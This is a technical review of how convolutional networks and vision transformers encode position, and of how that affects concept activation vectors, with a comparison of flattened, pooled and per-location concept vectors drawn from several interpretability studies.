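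To test whether a network uses position information, Islam and colleagues studied DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel in street scenes. They ran each image and its mirror image through the network and ranked the 2,048 channels by how much their average values changed. Setting the 500 most position-dependent channels to zero reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero reduced it to 70.5%. Mirroring also reverses the content of the image, and an asymmetric filter responds differently to reversed content wherever it appears. Rankings that corrected for this by flipping the filters gave a similar result. Street scenes have a regular layout, so the network probably relies on position more than an ordinary classifier does.

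### What downsampling adds

Downsampling speeds up the spread of the border mark, and it can also make a channel's total activation depend on position. In Zhang's example, a shift of one step changed the max-pooled output from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 1), which raised the channel's total from 2 to 4 as well as changing where it was active.

This kind of position information is periodic because it depends on how the object lines up with the sampling grid, so it cannot by itself distinguish the left half of the frame from the right. In ResNet50, which reduces an image 224 pixels wide to 7 locations across, the pattern would repeat every 32 pixels. Zhang's remedy is to blur each channel slightly before discarding locations, so that each remaining value includes some of its neighbours' values.

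Kayhan and van Gemert tested this blur together with their wider padding. They trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how often a network predicted the same class for an image under two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. An unmodified ResNet-50 did so 90.2% of the time. Wider padding raised this to 91.4%, blurring to 91.7%, and both together to 92.8%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the border and the sampling grid are largely separate causes.

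### Invariance learned from training images

A network can also learn to give the same output wherever an object is, even if its architecture doesn't guarantee this. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks on small images, such as handwritten digits or items of clothing, that always appeared at the left edge of a black canvas. They tested them on the same images in other places, so any errors came from the change of location. Without earlier training, most networks did badly away from the left edge, and only DenseNet-121 consistently did well on most of the datasets. Networks that had first trained on ImageNet always did better. With handwritten letters, for example, VGG16 was right 84% of the time after ImageNet training and 5% without it, where chance was 3.8%.

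VGG16 and ResNet-50 appear to fail for different reasons. In VGG16, the convolutional layers feed into a fully connected layer that has separate weights for every location, as a flattened concept vector does. If the object appears only on the left during training, this layer cannot learn how to weight the rest of the array. When Biscione and Bowers averaged each channel over the grid instead, VGG16 generalised almost perfectly (98%) without earlier training. ResNet-50 already averages over the grid, but it still failed at many locations, in a checkerboard pattern that researchers usually attribute to strides. Biscione and Bowers leave the difference unexplained, and downsampling alone cannot account for it because VGG16 also downsamples, though by max-pooling.

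They suspected that ImageNet training helps because its random cropping shifts each object around the frame. To test this, they trained VGG16 on letters placed all over the canvas and then on digits at the left edge only. The network recognised digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

To learn invariance to position, a network needs training objects all over the frame, but that is not sufficient. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and confined two letters to each. Although the training examples covered the whole canvas, the network learned to recognise each letter only in its own area and did not generalise to digits in new places. In another, they showed the letters T to Z only in the upper right quadrant and A to S only in the rest, with the same result. In photographs, some things rarely change places (the sky is usually at the top), so a network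 may not learn invariance for them.

Learned invariance can also disappear again. To track it, Biscione and Bowers compared the activations in the penultimate layer using cosine similarity. Let $T$ be the average similarity between an item and a shifted copy of it, and $U$ the average similarity between different items under the same shift. Their measure of invariance is

$$I = \frac{T - U}{1 - U}$$

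Subtracting $U$ prevents a network that responds identically to everything from getting a high score. The score was almost always below 0.2 without earlier training and averaged 0.83 for unfamiliar datasets after training on objects all over the canvas. It fell on average when the networks trained further on objects in one place. In networks that had learned to recognise three-dimensional objects anywhere, accuracy also fell, from at least 95% to 79.6%, after more training on the same objects at the left edge.

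The measure applies to the penultimate layer, so it does not show that earlier activations are invariant. A concept vector trained on a convolutional layer's flattened activations, using positive examples with the object in one place, has the same problem as VGG16's fully connected layer, even if the network's final output is the same wherever the object is.

Most of the networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2017. The mechanisms apply to any convolutional network that pads and downsamples, but the numbers may not carry over to newer designs.

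### How transformers encode position

Vision transformers need explicit position information because attention, the operation that exchanges information between patches, ignores their order. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of providing it. The older one adds a learned vector to each patch before the first layer, with a different vector for each of the 196 positions in the grid. The newer one, rotary encoding, instead rotates the vectors that attention compares at every layer. The angles depend on each patch's row and column, so attention depends on the offset between two patches.

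For the older method, Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each patch's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In ViT-B, a standard medium-sized transformer, 20 of the 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns. A linear classifier identified a patch's exact place from the rewritten activations 99.7% of the time, even when the image content had been shuffled (guessing would give 0.5%). Zeroing the 20 features reduced this to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%.

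The autoencoder does not reproduce the activations perfectly, and the part it misses also contains position information. When Mannes and colleagues added that part back, the classifier recovered to about 67%. The 20 features are not the only place where the network holds position information, but it clearly uses them. Moving them between patches of the same image reduced ImageNet accuracy from 81.2% to 56.0%, while replacing them with the features of the same patch in another image lowered it only to 80.8%.

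Mannes and colleagues found that position is kept in a small set of row and column features, but they tested only transformers, so this may not hold for convolutional networks. The transformers they tested receive a position label for every patch. A convolutional network receives no such label and must derive position from the border and the sampling grid, so there is less reason to expect it to keep position in so few features.

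Transformers with rotary encoding are a closer parallel to convolutional networks, because the encoding provides only the offsets between patches. Classifiers could still predict a patch's absolute row and column from the activations. After four layers, they were right for 95 to 100% of patches at the edge of the image but only 14 to 56% in the middle. Some of the position information came from extra tokens that belong to no patch, but when Mannes and colleagues blocked attention to these tokens, accuracy at the edge was still 72 to 91%. These transformers therefore get absolute position largely from the edge of the image, much as a convolutional network gets it from its padding.

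## How is spatial dependence defined and measured?

A layer can contain position information that a concept vector doesn't use, so Nicolson and colleagues define spatial dependence separately for activation arrays and concept vectors. Both definitions concern the concept's location relative to the image frame. The location can be a simple label, such as left or right, or something more detailed, such as a map of the pixels that show the concept.

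### Dependence in the activation array

Let $X_c^+$ be the set of images that contain concept $c$. For image $x_i$, let $a_i$ be the activation array and $\mu_i$ the concept's location. The layer's representation of the concept is spatially dependent if

$$\exists\, \phi : \ \forall x_i \in X_c^+, \quad \phi(a_i) = \mu_i$$

This means that some function $\phi$ recovers the location from the array alone, for every image that contains the concept.

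The requirement is weak because $\phi$ can be any function, even a lookup table that lists each image's array next to the correct location. Such a table fails only if two images with the concept in different places have exactly the same array, which is very unlikely with thousands of continuous values. Even the raw pixels of a photograph satisfy the definition. The made-up layer with one stripe channel fails it if we keep only the channel's total, which is 1 whether the stripes are on the left or the right. But most real layers would probably pass even after averaging over the grid, because Islam and colleagues could decode a photograph's cell from the averaged channels of a ResNet-18.

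Nicolson and colleagues expect convolutional layers to meet this definition because their receptive fields cover different regions of the image. A layer must meet it to have a spatially dependent concept vector, but meeting it is not very informative by itself. A more informative test would restrict $\phi$ to simple functions and measure how accurately it finds the location in new images. Linear functions are the most relevant because a concept vector can use only the position information that a weighted sum can extract.

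### Dependence in the concept vector

For the second definition, let $A_{\mu_1}$ be the activation arrays of images with the concept at location $\mu_1$, and $A_{\mu_2}$ those of images with it at $\mu_2$. A concept vector $v$ is spatially dependent with respect to the two locations if

$$a \cdot v > a' \cdot v \quad \text{for all } a \in A_{\mu_1},\ a' \in A_{\mu_2}$$

If $\mu_1$ is the left and $\mu_2$ the right, every image with stripes on the left must produce a higher response than every image with stripes on the right. The classifier's constant $b$ does not affect this comparison, since it would add the same amount to both responses.

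For any finite set of images, this is the same as the lowest response on the left exceeding the highest response on the right. We can then place a threshold $t$ between the two and sort the images by location without error, using the rule "left if $a \cdot v > t$, otherwise right". This rule is a function $\phi$ of the kind that the first definition requires. A spatially dependent vector therefore implies spatially dependent activations, at least for those images and locations, but not the other way round.

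The second definition is very strict, whereas the first is weak. With 100 images for each location there are 10,000 pairs, and a single exception disqualifies the vector. Suppose a vector responds in proportion to an object's area, and twice as strongly on the left as on the right. The smallest object in Elements (48 pixels) would produce a response of 48² = 2,304 on the left, and the largest (80 pixels) would produce 80²/2 = 3,200 on the right. Because the response on the right is larger for this pair, the vector would not count as spatially dependent, even though moving any object from left to right halves the vector's response.

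The definition also ignores the size of the difference. A vector would satisfy it if every response on the left were higher, even by an amount too small to matter in practice. The definition still suits Nicolson and colleagues' purpose of rejecting the hypothesis that concept vectors cannot be spatially dependent, because one clear case is enough to reject it. But a vector that fails the definition may still depend on location.

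### Comparing distributions of responses

Nicolson and colleagues apply the definition less strictly in their experiments. Their Elements test used vectors and images for stripes on the left, on the right and anywhere. They plotted the distributions of the dot products and took the clear separation between left and right as evidence of spatial dependence. A few overlapping images would not change that conclusion.

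They judge the separation from the plots, but it is easy to measure as the share of left-right pairs in which the image with the concept on the left has the higher response (the area under the ROC curve). Two identical distributions give 50%, and the strict definition requires 100%. In the example with object areas, if all sizes between 48 and 80 pixels are equally likely, the object on the left has the higher response in about 95% of pairs. This percentage describes the vector much better than just recording that it fails the strict definition.

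The comparison needs images that differ in the concept's location but are otherwise similar. For instance, if the objects on the left were also larger, a vector that responded only to size would appear to depend on location.

### Spatial norms

Nicolson and colleagues also measure spatial dependence from the vector alone, without passing new images through the network. They rearrange the flattened vector into the activation array's original shape, $H$ by $W$ by $D$, and compute the length of the part that belongs to each location:

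$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{h,w,d}^2}$$

They call the resulting grid of numbers the vector's spatial norms and display it as a heat map. If the whole vector has length one, the squares of the spatial norms add up to one, so a perfectly even map on ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid would have a value of 1/7, or about 0.14, at every location.

To see what the spatial norms measure, we can split the vector's response into contributions from each location. Let $a_{h,w}$ and $v_{h,w}$ be the lists of $D$ activations and $D$ weights at one location. Then

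$$a \cdot v = \sum_{h,w} a_{h,w} \cdot v_{h,w}, \qquad |a_{h,w} \cdot v_{h,w}| \le \|a_{h,w}\| \, S_{h,w}$$

The inequality on the right is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for dot products. The same reasoning applies to the directional derivative behind the TCAV score, with the gradient in place of the activations. A location where the spatial norm is zero contributes nothing to either quantity. A large norm makes a large contribution possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the channels with large weights may be inactive or their contributions may cancel. The map therefore shows how much each region could contribute to the directional derivative for a given size of gradient, although Nicolson and colleagues describe it as showing which regions contribute most.

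An alternative is the spatial mean, which averages the weights at each location instead of taking their length:

$$M_{h,w} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{h,w,d}$$

Nicolson and colleagues prefer the spatial norm to the spatial mean because positive and negative weights can cancel in the mean even when the location matters a lot. Suppose a location has two channels with weights 3 and −3, and the gradient there is (2, −2). The location contributes 3 × 2 + (−3) × (−2) = 12 to the directional derivative, but its spatial mean is 0. Its spatial norm is about 4.2.

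They still find the means useful for showing the direction of a region's effect, which the norm hides by squaring the weights. But this works only if the gradients are positive, because a location with positive weights contributes a negative amount if the output falls as those channels become more active.

### Maps for red and striped vectors

For Elements, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for "red" with red objects anywhere in the frame, and for "red left" and "red right" with red objects only on that side. They averaged the spatial norms of each concept's vectors over repeated training runs, usually 30. The average map was even for "red", but had high norms on the left for "red left" and on the right for "red right".

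They couldn't move the stripes in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out part of each image. Covering the middle produced a probe dataset for "striped edges", and covering the edges produced one for "striped middle". The average map for ordinary "striped" vectors was again even, while the "striped edges" map had high norms around the edges and the "striped middle" map had them in the middle. Some regions in the maps for restricted concepts had norms close to zero.

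These results are easiest to understand with the averaging method of training, which makes the weights at each location proportional to the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative images there. The spatial norm is the length of this difference, so it is large wherever the two sets of images differ consistently. If both sets are grey in the middle, their activations there will be nearly the same and the norm will be small. The negatives need the same grey area as the positives, because otherwise the classifier could separate the two sets by the grey area alone. Nicolson and colleagues therefore use a separate negative set for each version.

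The maps therefore reflect the composition of the probe dataset as well as the network. Late in a ResNet-50, receptive fields can cover most or all of the image, so stripes at the edge could in principle have changed the activations everywhere. But the highest norms appeared roughly where the concept was in the image, so the network's activations must have kept much of the original layout. When receptive fields are larger, we should be more careful about treating a location in the map as a location in the image, because an object can also affect activations some distance away.

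### Why single maps are uneven

The even map for "striped" is an average. When Nicolson and colleagues plotted the spatial norms of individual "striped" vectors in a late block of ResNet-50, each map was uneven, and the high values were in different places from one map to the next. All the vectors were trained on the same positive images, so the differences came from the random negative images. The researchers conclude that the spatial dependencies of individual vectors cancel out over repeated training runs.

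Spatial norms are never negative, so they can't literally cancel out when averaged, but differences between vectors can even out. Suppose one vector has norms of 0.8 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and another has 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.7 on both sides, even though each vector has larger weights on one side. An even average therefore suggests that the vectors have no strong preference in common. Each vector can still depend on location, which matters to a researcher who uses only one.

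Single vectors can be expected to differ this much. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated concept vectors trained on simple data and measured how well they still separated the two groups. The classifier's loss, a measure of its errors, stayed fairly low over a wide range of angles in two dimensions, and the effect was stronger in three. A flattened vector has far more dimensions, so it can be rotated in many more directions without adding errors.

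Averaging the norms can also hide a preference that the vectors do share. Let $v^r$ be the vector from training run $r$, $R$ the number of runs and $\bar{v}$ the average of the vectors. The mean squared norm at a location is then

$$\frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left(S^r_{h,w}\right)^2 = \|\bar{v}_{h,w}\|^2 + \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \|v^r_{h,w} - \bar{v}_{h,w}\|^2$$

The first term comes from the part the vectors share, and the second from the part that changes between runs. Nicolson and colleagues average the norms without squaring them, but the variable part inflates their maps in much the same way.

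This variable part can be large. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, compared vectors for medical concepts in skin images, again with 30 per concept. In a late block of ResNet50, two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). For 30 vectors of length one, this implies that the shared part accounts for about 32% of the squared length and the variable part for 68%.

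If the shared part were twice as long on the left as on the right, and the variable part were the same size on both sides, then with the proportions above the averaged map would be only about 1.2 times as high on the left, which could easily look uniform. The medical vectors classified poorly, with accuracies of 50 to 65%, whereas the "striped" vectors for ImageNet had accuracies above 96%. The "striped" vectors may therefore be more similar to each other, and their averaged map may hide less of the spatial dependence.

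Using more negative images would make concept vectors less variable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* keeps the positive images fixed and proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random negatives. Measurements on ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" confirm the trend. Averaging over $s$ independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to $1/s$.

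To benefit from repeated runs, however, we would have to average the vectors before computing the spatial norms. Random differences can then cancel, because the weights can be positive or negative. If we average the norms instead, the second term in the equation above settles at a fixed value, however many runs we add. Neither approach removes a bias in the positive images, and adding more negative images only gives a more precise estimate of the biased vector.

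### Even maps and equal responses

The spatial norms depend only on the vector, but the vector's response also depends on which channels are active in an image. An even map is therefore different from a response that is the same everywhere, as two made-up vectors show.

Suppose a layer has two locations, left and right, and two channels. Channel 1 is 1 where there are stripes and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 is always 0.

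| Vector | Weights on the left | Weights on the right | Spatial norms (left, right) | Response to stripes on the left | Response to stripes on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uneven map | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.24, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The vector with the even map responds to stripes only on the left. Its weights on the right are just as large, but they belong to a channel that stripes don't activate. The vector is therefore spatially dependent by the strict definition, although its map doesn't show it.

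The other vector responds equally to stripes on either side, although its norm is more than twice as large on the left. The extra weight has no effect because channel 2 is never active. Something similar could happen in a real network even if channel 2 were active. If it responded to grass, and the negative images often had grass on the left, the classifier might learn a weight of −2 for grass there. The spatial norm on the left would still be 2.24, and striped images without grass would still produce equal responses on both sides.

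When a layer has many channels, chance alone can also easily produce an even map. If we drew all 100,352 weights for ResNet50 at random from a normal distribution, each spatial norm would combine 2,048 independent weights, and the norms would typically vary by less than 2% across the grid. But the weights at different locations would be unrelated, so the response to stripes would change unpredictably as they moved.

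The norm measures the overall size of the weights at each location but not which channels have the largest weights. If the weights were identical at every location, the map would be even. The responses would also be equal, as long as the channels responded to stripes in the same way everywhere.

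## Should a concept vector use the same weights at every location?

Pooling the activations before training guarantees equal weights at every location, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue for doing so. Training a flattened vector requires learning the concept separately at each location, which takes more images to cover all the places where the concept can occur. The vector's many extra weights also make it more likely to fit the chance patterns described earlier.

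According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), several earlier methods that built on the original one averaged the activations over the grid to save memory.

### What equal weights remove

To see what pooling changes, we can split a flattened vector's response into two parts. Let $\bar{v}_d$ be the average weight of channel $d$ over all locations, $\bar{a}_d$ its average activation and $s_d$ its total activation. Then

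$$a \cdot v = \sum_{d} \bar{v}_d \, s_d + \sum_{h,w,d} (v_{h,w,d} - \bar{v}_d)(a_{h,w,d} - \bar{a}_d)$$

This comes from writing each weight as the channel's average weight plus a deviation. A channel's deviations add up to zero, so subtracting $\bar{a}_d$ from its activations doesn't change the result.

The first term depends only on how active each channel is in total. The second depends on where each channel is active, and it is positive when channels are most active at the locations where their weights are highest. If the weights are the same everywhere, every deviation is zero, so only the first term, the pooled vector's response, remains.

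With the averaging method of training, pooling removes exactly the second term. Adding a channel's flattened weights over all locations gives

$$\sum_{h,w} v_{h,w,d} = \bar{s}_d^{\,+} - \bar{s}_d^{\,-}$$

where $\bar{s}_d^{\,+}$ and $\bar{s}_d^{\,-}$ are the average totals for the positive and negative images. It therefore makes no difference whether the researcher pools the activations before training or the weights afterwards. A trained classifier offers no such shortcut, because the best boundary for pooled activations may rely on different channels.

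This also shows why pooling reduces noise. If the chance errors in a channel's 49 weights were independent and equally large, averaging the weights would reduce the error to a seventh of its size. The real reduction is probably smaller, since neighbouring locations have overlapping receptive fields.

Pooling still leaves too many solutions. There are 2,048 weights for 100 training images, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that many pooled vectors can sort all the training images correctly. A pooled vector can therefore fit chance patterns in the set of active channels, though not in where those channels are active.

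### Vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much concept vectors rely on things other than the concept. For their concepts, they used 148 kinds of object, such as cars and buildings, from Broden, a collection of images with labelled pixels. Each kind appeared in at least 150 images and took up at least 1% of the image area. For each kind, they trained a flattened vector as described earlier and tested it on 100 images with the object and 100 without it.

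They then collected 50 new images without the object that the vector wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second vector with these as the positives. The second "horse" vector, for example, was never trained on a horse. The second vectors still recognised their objects with 74% average accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

Some of this accuracy may come from features of the object itself. The false positives for "dog" seem to have included other animals, which share fur and legs with dogs. But the false positives for "car" included roads and buildings, which a detector shouldn't need to recognize a car.

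The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because both vectors for an object were computed with the same negative images. With the averaging method, two random sets of images would produce vectors with a similarity of about 0.5 if a third random set served as the negatives for both, because both vectors would contain the third set's random variation. The comparison with sinks and toilets is therefore fair only if those vectors also shared their negatives.

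This experiment shows that high accuracy does not establish what a vector represents. The experiment used only flattened vectors, so other tests are needed to determine whether pooling helps.

### Location maps and segmentation masks

One of these tests uses a map of where a vector's response comes from. Each location contributes the sum of its activations times their weights, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant:

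$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{d} v_{h,w,d} \, a_{h,w,d}$$

The map's values add up to $a \cdot v + b$, the classifier's full output. Each value includes a share of the constant $b$, because without it a map could be positive or negative everywhere and show very little. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image, smooth it and display the positive values. Unlike a map of spatial norms, this map depends on the image as well as the vector.

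The same sum can be used for training if the researcher has a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shrink the mask to the size of the activation grid and train the weights to predict, at every location, whether the object is there. If $m_{h,w}$ is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, and $p_{h,w}$ is the predicted probability, training minimises the average of

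$$-m_{h,w} \log p_{h,w} - (1 - m_{h,w}) \log (1 - p_{h,w})$$

over all locations and images. An ordinary concept vector gets one label per image, whereas this method gets 49. If each location has its own weights, they still learn only from that location's label in each image. With shared weights, all 49 labels train the same 2,048 weights.

The two kinds of training produced different vectors. For "car", the maps of ordinary vectors often highlighted wheels and the road beneath them. The mask-trained vectors responded more evenly across the car, apparently to textures such as shiny metal. Training with masks favors features that cover the whole object, which may not be the ones that best distinguish it from other things.

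Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried a mixed vector, which is the average of an ordinary vector and a mask-trained one, and a joint vector, which is trained on both tasks at once.

### Flattened and pooled vectors compared

The table below gives each method's scores, averaged over five repetitions, with the flattened vector's score first and the pooled vector's second. For the second accuracy column, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the object. The segmentation score is the percentage of the map's positive values that fall inside the mask.

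| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, new backgrounds (%) | Segmentation score (%) | Robustness to mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 → 84.8 | 55.1 → 57.1 | 16.1 → 18.6 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4 → 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.9 | 14.3 → 15.5 | 0.983 → 0.993 |
| Segmentation masks | 63.3 → 72.8 | 59.0 → 60.7 | 23.1 → 22.5 | 0.996 → 0.998 |
| Mixed | 83.1 → 84.8 | 57.1 → 58.6 | 19.3 → 20.5 | 0.992 → 0.996 |
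| Joint | 81.5 → 82.1 | 54.4 → 54.7 | 14.7 → 15.2 | 0.994 → 0.996 |

The pooled vectors did better on nearly every measure with one forty-ninth as many weights, although some of the gains are no larger than the variation between repetitions. Mask-trained vectors gained the most accuracy, perhaps because shared weights let them use all 49 labels together. Their segmentation score fell slightly, the one exception in the table, although Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that pooled vectors consistently have higher segmentation scores.

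Pooling barely reduced the vectors' reliance on the background. When the backgrounds changed, the flattened and pooled classifiers both lost about 28 percentage points of accuracy, which left them not far above guessing. Most of this reliance must come from which channels the vectors use, not from separate weights for each location.

The last column measures how much the response changes when the image is mirrored. If $\Delta a$ is the resulting change in the activation array, the score is 1 minus the average of

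$$\frac{|v \cdot \Delta a|}{\|\Delta a\|}$$

for a vector of length one. These scores are hard to judge on their own, because a random vector with 100,352 weights would score about 0.997 simply by being nearly at right angles to any given change. The comparison between the two kinds of vector is more informative. For classifiers, pooling reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by about half, from 0.011 to 0.005. It would have removed it entirely if mirroring the image only mirrored the activation array, but a filter that detects edges leaning left, say, responds differently to a mirrored edge.

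Pooling helped less consistently with image changes that had less to do with location. Robustness to turning the image grey fell slightly for four of the five methods. Pooling also changed how similar the vectors for different concepts were. Their average similarity rose from 0.206 to 0.362 with the difference of averages, but fell from 0.336 to 0.055 with segmentation masks.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of positive training images from 10 to 250, with equally many negatives. They found that classifiers and mask-trained vectors became steadily more accurate as the number grew. The difference of averages worked well with few images but did not improve with more, so they recommend it for small probe datasets.

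Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for "dog" with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using images that contained dogs. A small step along the flattened vectors raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. With pooled vectors, the scores were closer to 50% overall and varied less between training methods. The peaks for some related classes, such as primates, were also smaller. They regard this as an improvement, but primates share some features with dogs, so a score above 50% isn't necessarily an error.

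### The upper corners of "building" images

The location maps showed that vectors for "building" often responded strongly to the upper corners of the image, which the accuracy scores could not reveal. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corners help distinguish outdoor photographs from indoor ones, possibly by indicating whether there is sky. The pattern was much weaker in pooled vectors but did not disappear.

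The flattened vectors could have learned this response by giving larger weights to the corners. A pooled vector has the same weights everywhere, so if it responds only to the corner of a uniform sky, the channel values there must differ from those in the rest of the sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that zero padding causes this, which fits the earlier evidence that padding affects activations near the border, but they did not test it by changing the padding.

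Shifting the activation array therefore doesn't change a pooled vector, but shifting the image may. Islam and colleagues demonstrated that position information can survive in the pooled channels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call pooled vectors "translation-invariant", which is correct only for shifts of the activation array.

### When place is part of the concept

The results above favour pooling for objects, but objects are the easiest case because what counts as a car, for example, doesn't depend on its location. A test that gives higher scores to vectors unaffected by mirroring is suitable only for concepts where left and right don't matter, so a good vector for "stripes on the left" should score badly on it.

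If the channels respond the same way everywhere, a pooled vector cannot represent such a concept. Dark borders around a photograph are another example, since the same dark pixels in the middle would not be a border. For these concepts, the researcher wants to measure the second term in the split response, which pooling discards.

As a compromise between the two kinds of vector, a researcher could represent "stripes on the left" by pooling the left and right halves of the grid separately. In ResNet50, this would give 4,096 weights instead of 2,048 or 100,352 (the middle column would have to go to one half or be shared). The vector could then distinguish left from right without learning separate weights for locations that don't need to be told apart.

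Pooling can also hide a small object, even when its location doesn't matter. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at the object's location and 0.05 at the other 48 locations. The object contributes 1 to the total and the background contributes 2.4. If the background activation is 0.08 in another image, its contribution rises by 1.44 to 3.84, which changes the total more than adding or removing the object would. Wang and Lee raise this concern about whole-layer concept vectors in general in *Exploring Concept Contribution Spatially* (2022). A flattened vector can avoid the problem only if the object usually appears in the same place. Otherwise, the researcher needs a different way to summarise the grid or a score for each location.

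### Mean or maximum?

Taking each channel's maximum instead of its mean makes small objects easier to detect. In the example above, the maximum is 1 with the object and 0.05 without it, rising only to 0.08 with the slightly stronger background. The maximum stays the same if an object grows to cover more locations at the same activation, whereas the mean increases. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect max pooling to work well for this reason, but they did not test it.

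But the maximum depends on a single location, so one strong response to something irrelevant can determine the result. It also cannot distinguish a small striped object from an image full of stripes. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which trains a network so that separate directions in a layer stand for chosen concepts, therefore recommends different summaries for different concepts. It uses the mean for low-level concepts such as textures, which can appear all over the image, and the maximum, or the mean of the positive values, for objects, which usually occur in one place.

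Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, compared several ways of summarizing activations across locations in networks trained on ImageNet. They grouped images with similar activations and examined what each group had in common. Keeping all the locations separate produced fewer groups than any summary that used the mean. In one early layer of Inception V3, a convolutional network, using the maximum put pictures with an artificial white background in the same group as photographs with bright areas. Using the mean separated the two kinds of image but split the white-background pictures into three groups. Using the mean and standard deviation together kept most of the white-background pictures in one group.

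The standard deviation helps because it distinguishes a strong response in a few places from a weak response everywhere, even when both have the same mean. More groups are not necessarily better, though, and the white background is only one example. The background also fills much of the image, so it is a poor test of how well the maximum detects small objects.

Neither the mean nor the maximum solves the binding problem. In the earlier example, the stripe and triangle channels both have a maximum of 1 in images A and B, whether or not the triangle is the striped object. Max pooling also complicates the TCAV score, because the detector's response is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the whole array. Copying the channel weights to every location, as researchers do after mean pooling, gives a vector whose response differs from that of the max-pooled detector.

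### Keeping a score for each location

A vector can use the same weights at every location without pooling the grid first. If $a_{h,w}$ holds the channel values at one location and $v$ holds the channel weights, the researcher can calculate a score $a_{h,w} \cdot v$ for each location. These scores add up to the pooled response, but the map of scores also shows where the concept is. The researcher can then sum them, take the highest or look only at one part of the frame. Taking the highest score is different from taking each channel's maximum, because all the channel values in that score come from the same location. Researchers can also use the map for training, as in the mask-trained vectors with shared weights.

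*Net2Vec* already used the same weights at every location in 2018, although it only recorded whether each activation was among the top 0.5% for its filter. It also trained separate vectors on spatially averaged activations to classify whole images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, marking an object's pixels worked best with 16 filters, whereas classifying images kept improving up to about 50 for most kinds of concept, possibly because classification can also use the object's surroundings. *Concept Embedding Analysis* describes a later version that scores a small window of neighbouring locations instead of a single one, for more context.

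Wang and Lee trained a classifier on the channel values at individual locations. They used images filled with a texture such as stripes, so that every location could count as a positive example, and applied the resulting vector to VGG19. The highest local score for "striped" was between 5.64 and 9.10 in four zebra photographs, and between 2.07 and 3.94 in pictures of a boat, hay, an elephant and a butterfly. They also multiplied the vector by the gradient at each location to map where stripes raised the zebra output, and the highest values fell on the zebras.

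These are only a few pictures, and Wang and Lee overstate the benefit of scoring each location separately when they say it removes interference from the background. In one of the late layers they used, each location has a receptive field 116 pixels wide, about half the width of a standard image, so the score for a location on the zebra can still depend on the grass around it.

### Recent location-wise methods

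More recent methods find many concepts at once. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) treat every location in every image as a separate observation and describe its activations as a weighted combination of concept directions. They argue that pooling first would average out local details such as an animal's ears. Each direction has one weight per channel, as a pooled vector does, but its strength can vary by location.

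To name the directions, the method has a language model propose 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. It then draws a small red circle at each point of a grid over the image and uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to measure how well the marked image fits each phrase. The method uses these scores as the strengths of the concepts at each location and learns the directions that best reconstruct the classifier's activations from those strengths.

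Akash and colleagues tested their method on ResNet34 with 500 ImageNet classes. They removed the most important concepts from the activations, which should make the classifier fail. Their method scored 0.902 on this deletion test, where higher is better, and three other methods scored 0.939, 0.808 and 0.545. When the method learned the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP, its score fell to 0.507. Both versions kept the locations separate, so that alone cannot explain the high score.

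The method did best on photographs of the retina, with a deletion score of 0.954 compared with 0.863 for the best alternative. Akash and colleagues attribute this result to the signs of disease being small. That explanation would fit the argument against pooling small objects, but the methods also differ in other ways.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for each patch instead of its pooled features. Keeping the patches separate helps identify how concepts are related. Fields and cows often appear in the same photographs, so image-level activations could suggest that one concept is part of the other, but fields and cows are much less likely to occur in the same patch. CLIP's patch activations are noisy, so Wittenmayer and colleagues smooth them over patches with similar content before training the autoencoder.

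*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) builds the smoothing into the autoencoder itself. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained on each patch independently, so shuffling the patches would not change its training loss. As a result, training does not favor a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. Shuffling the locations likewise does not change the sum in a pooled vector.

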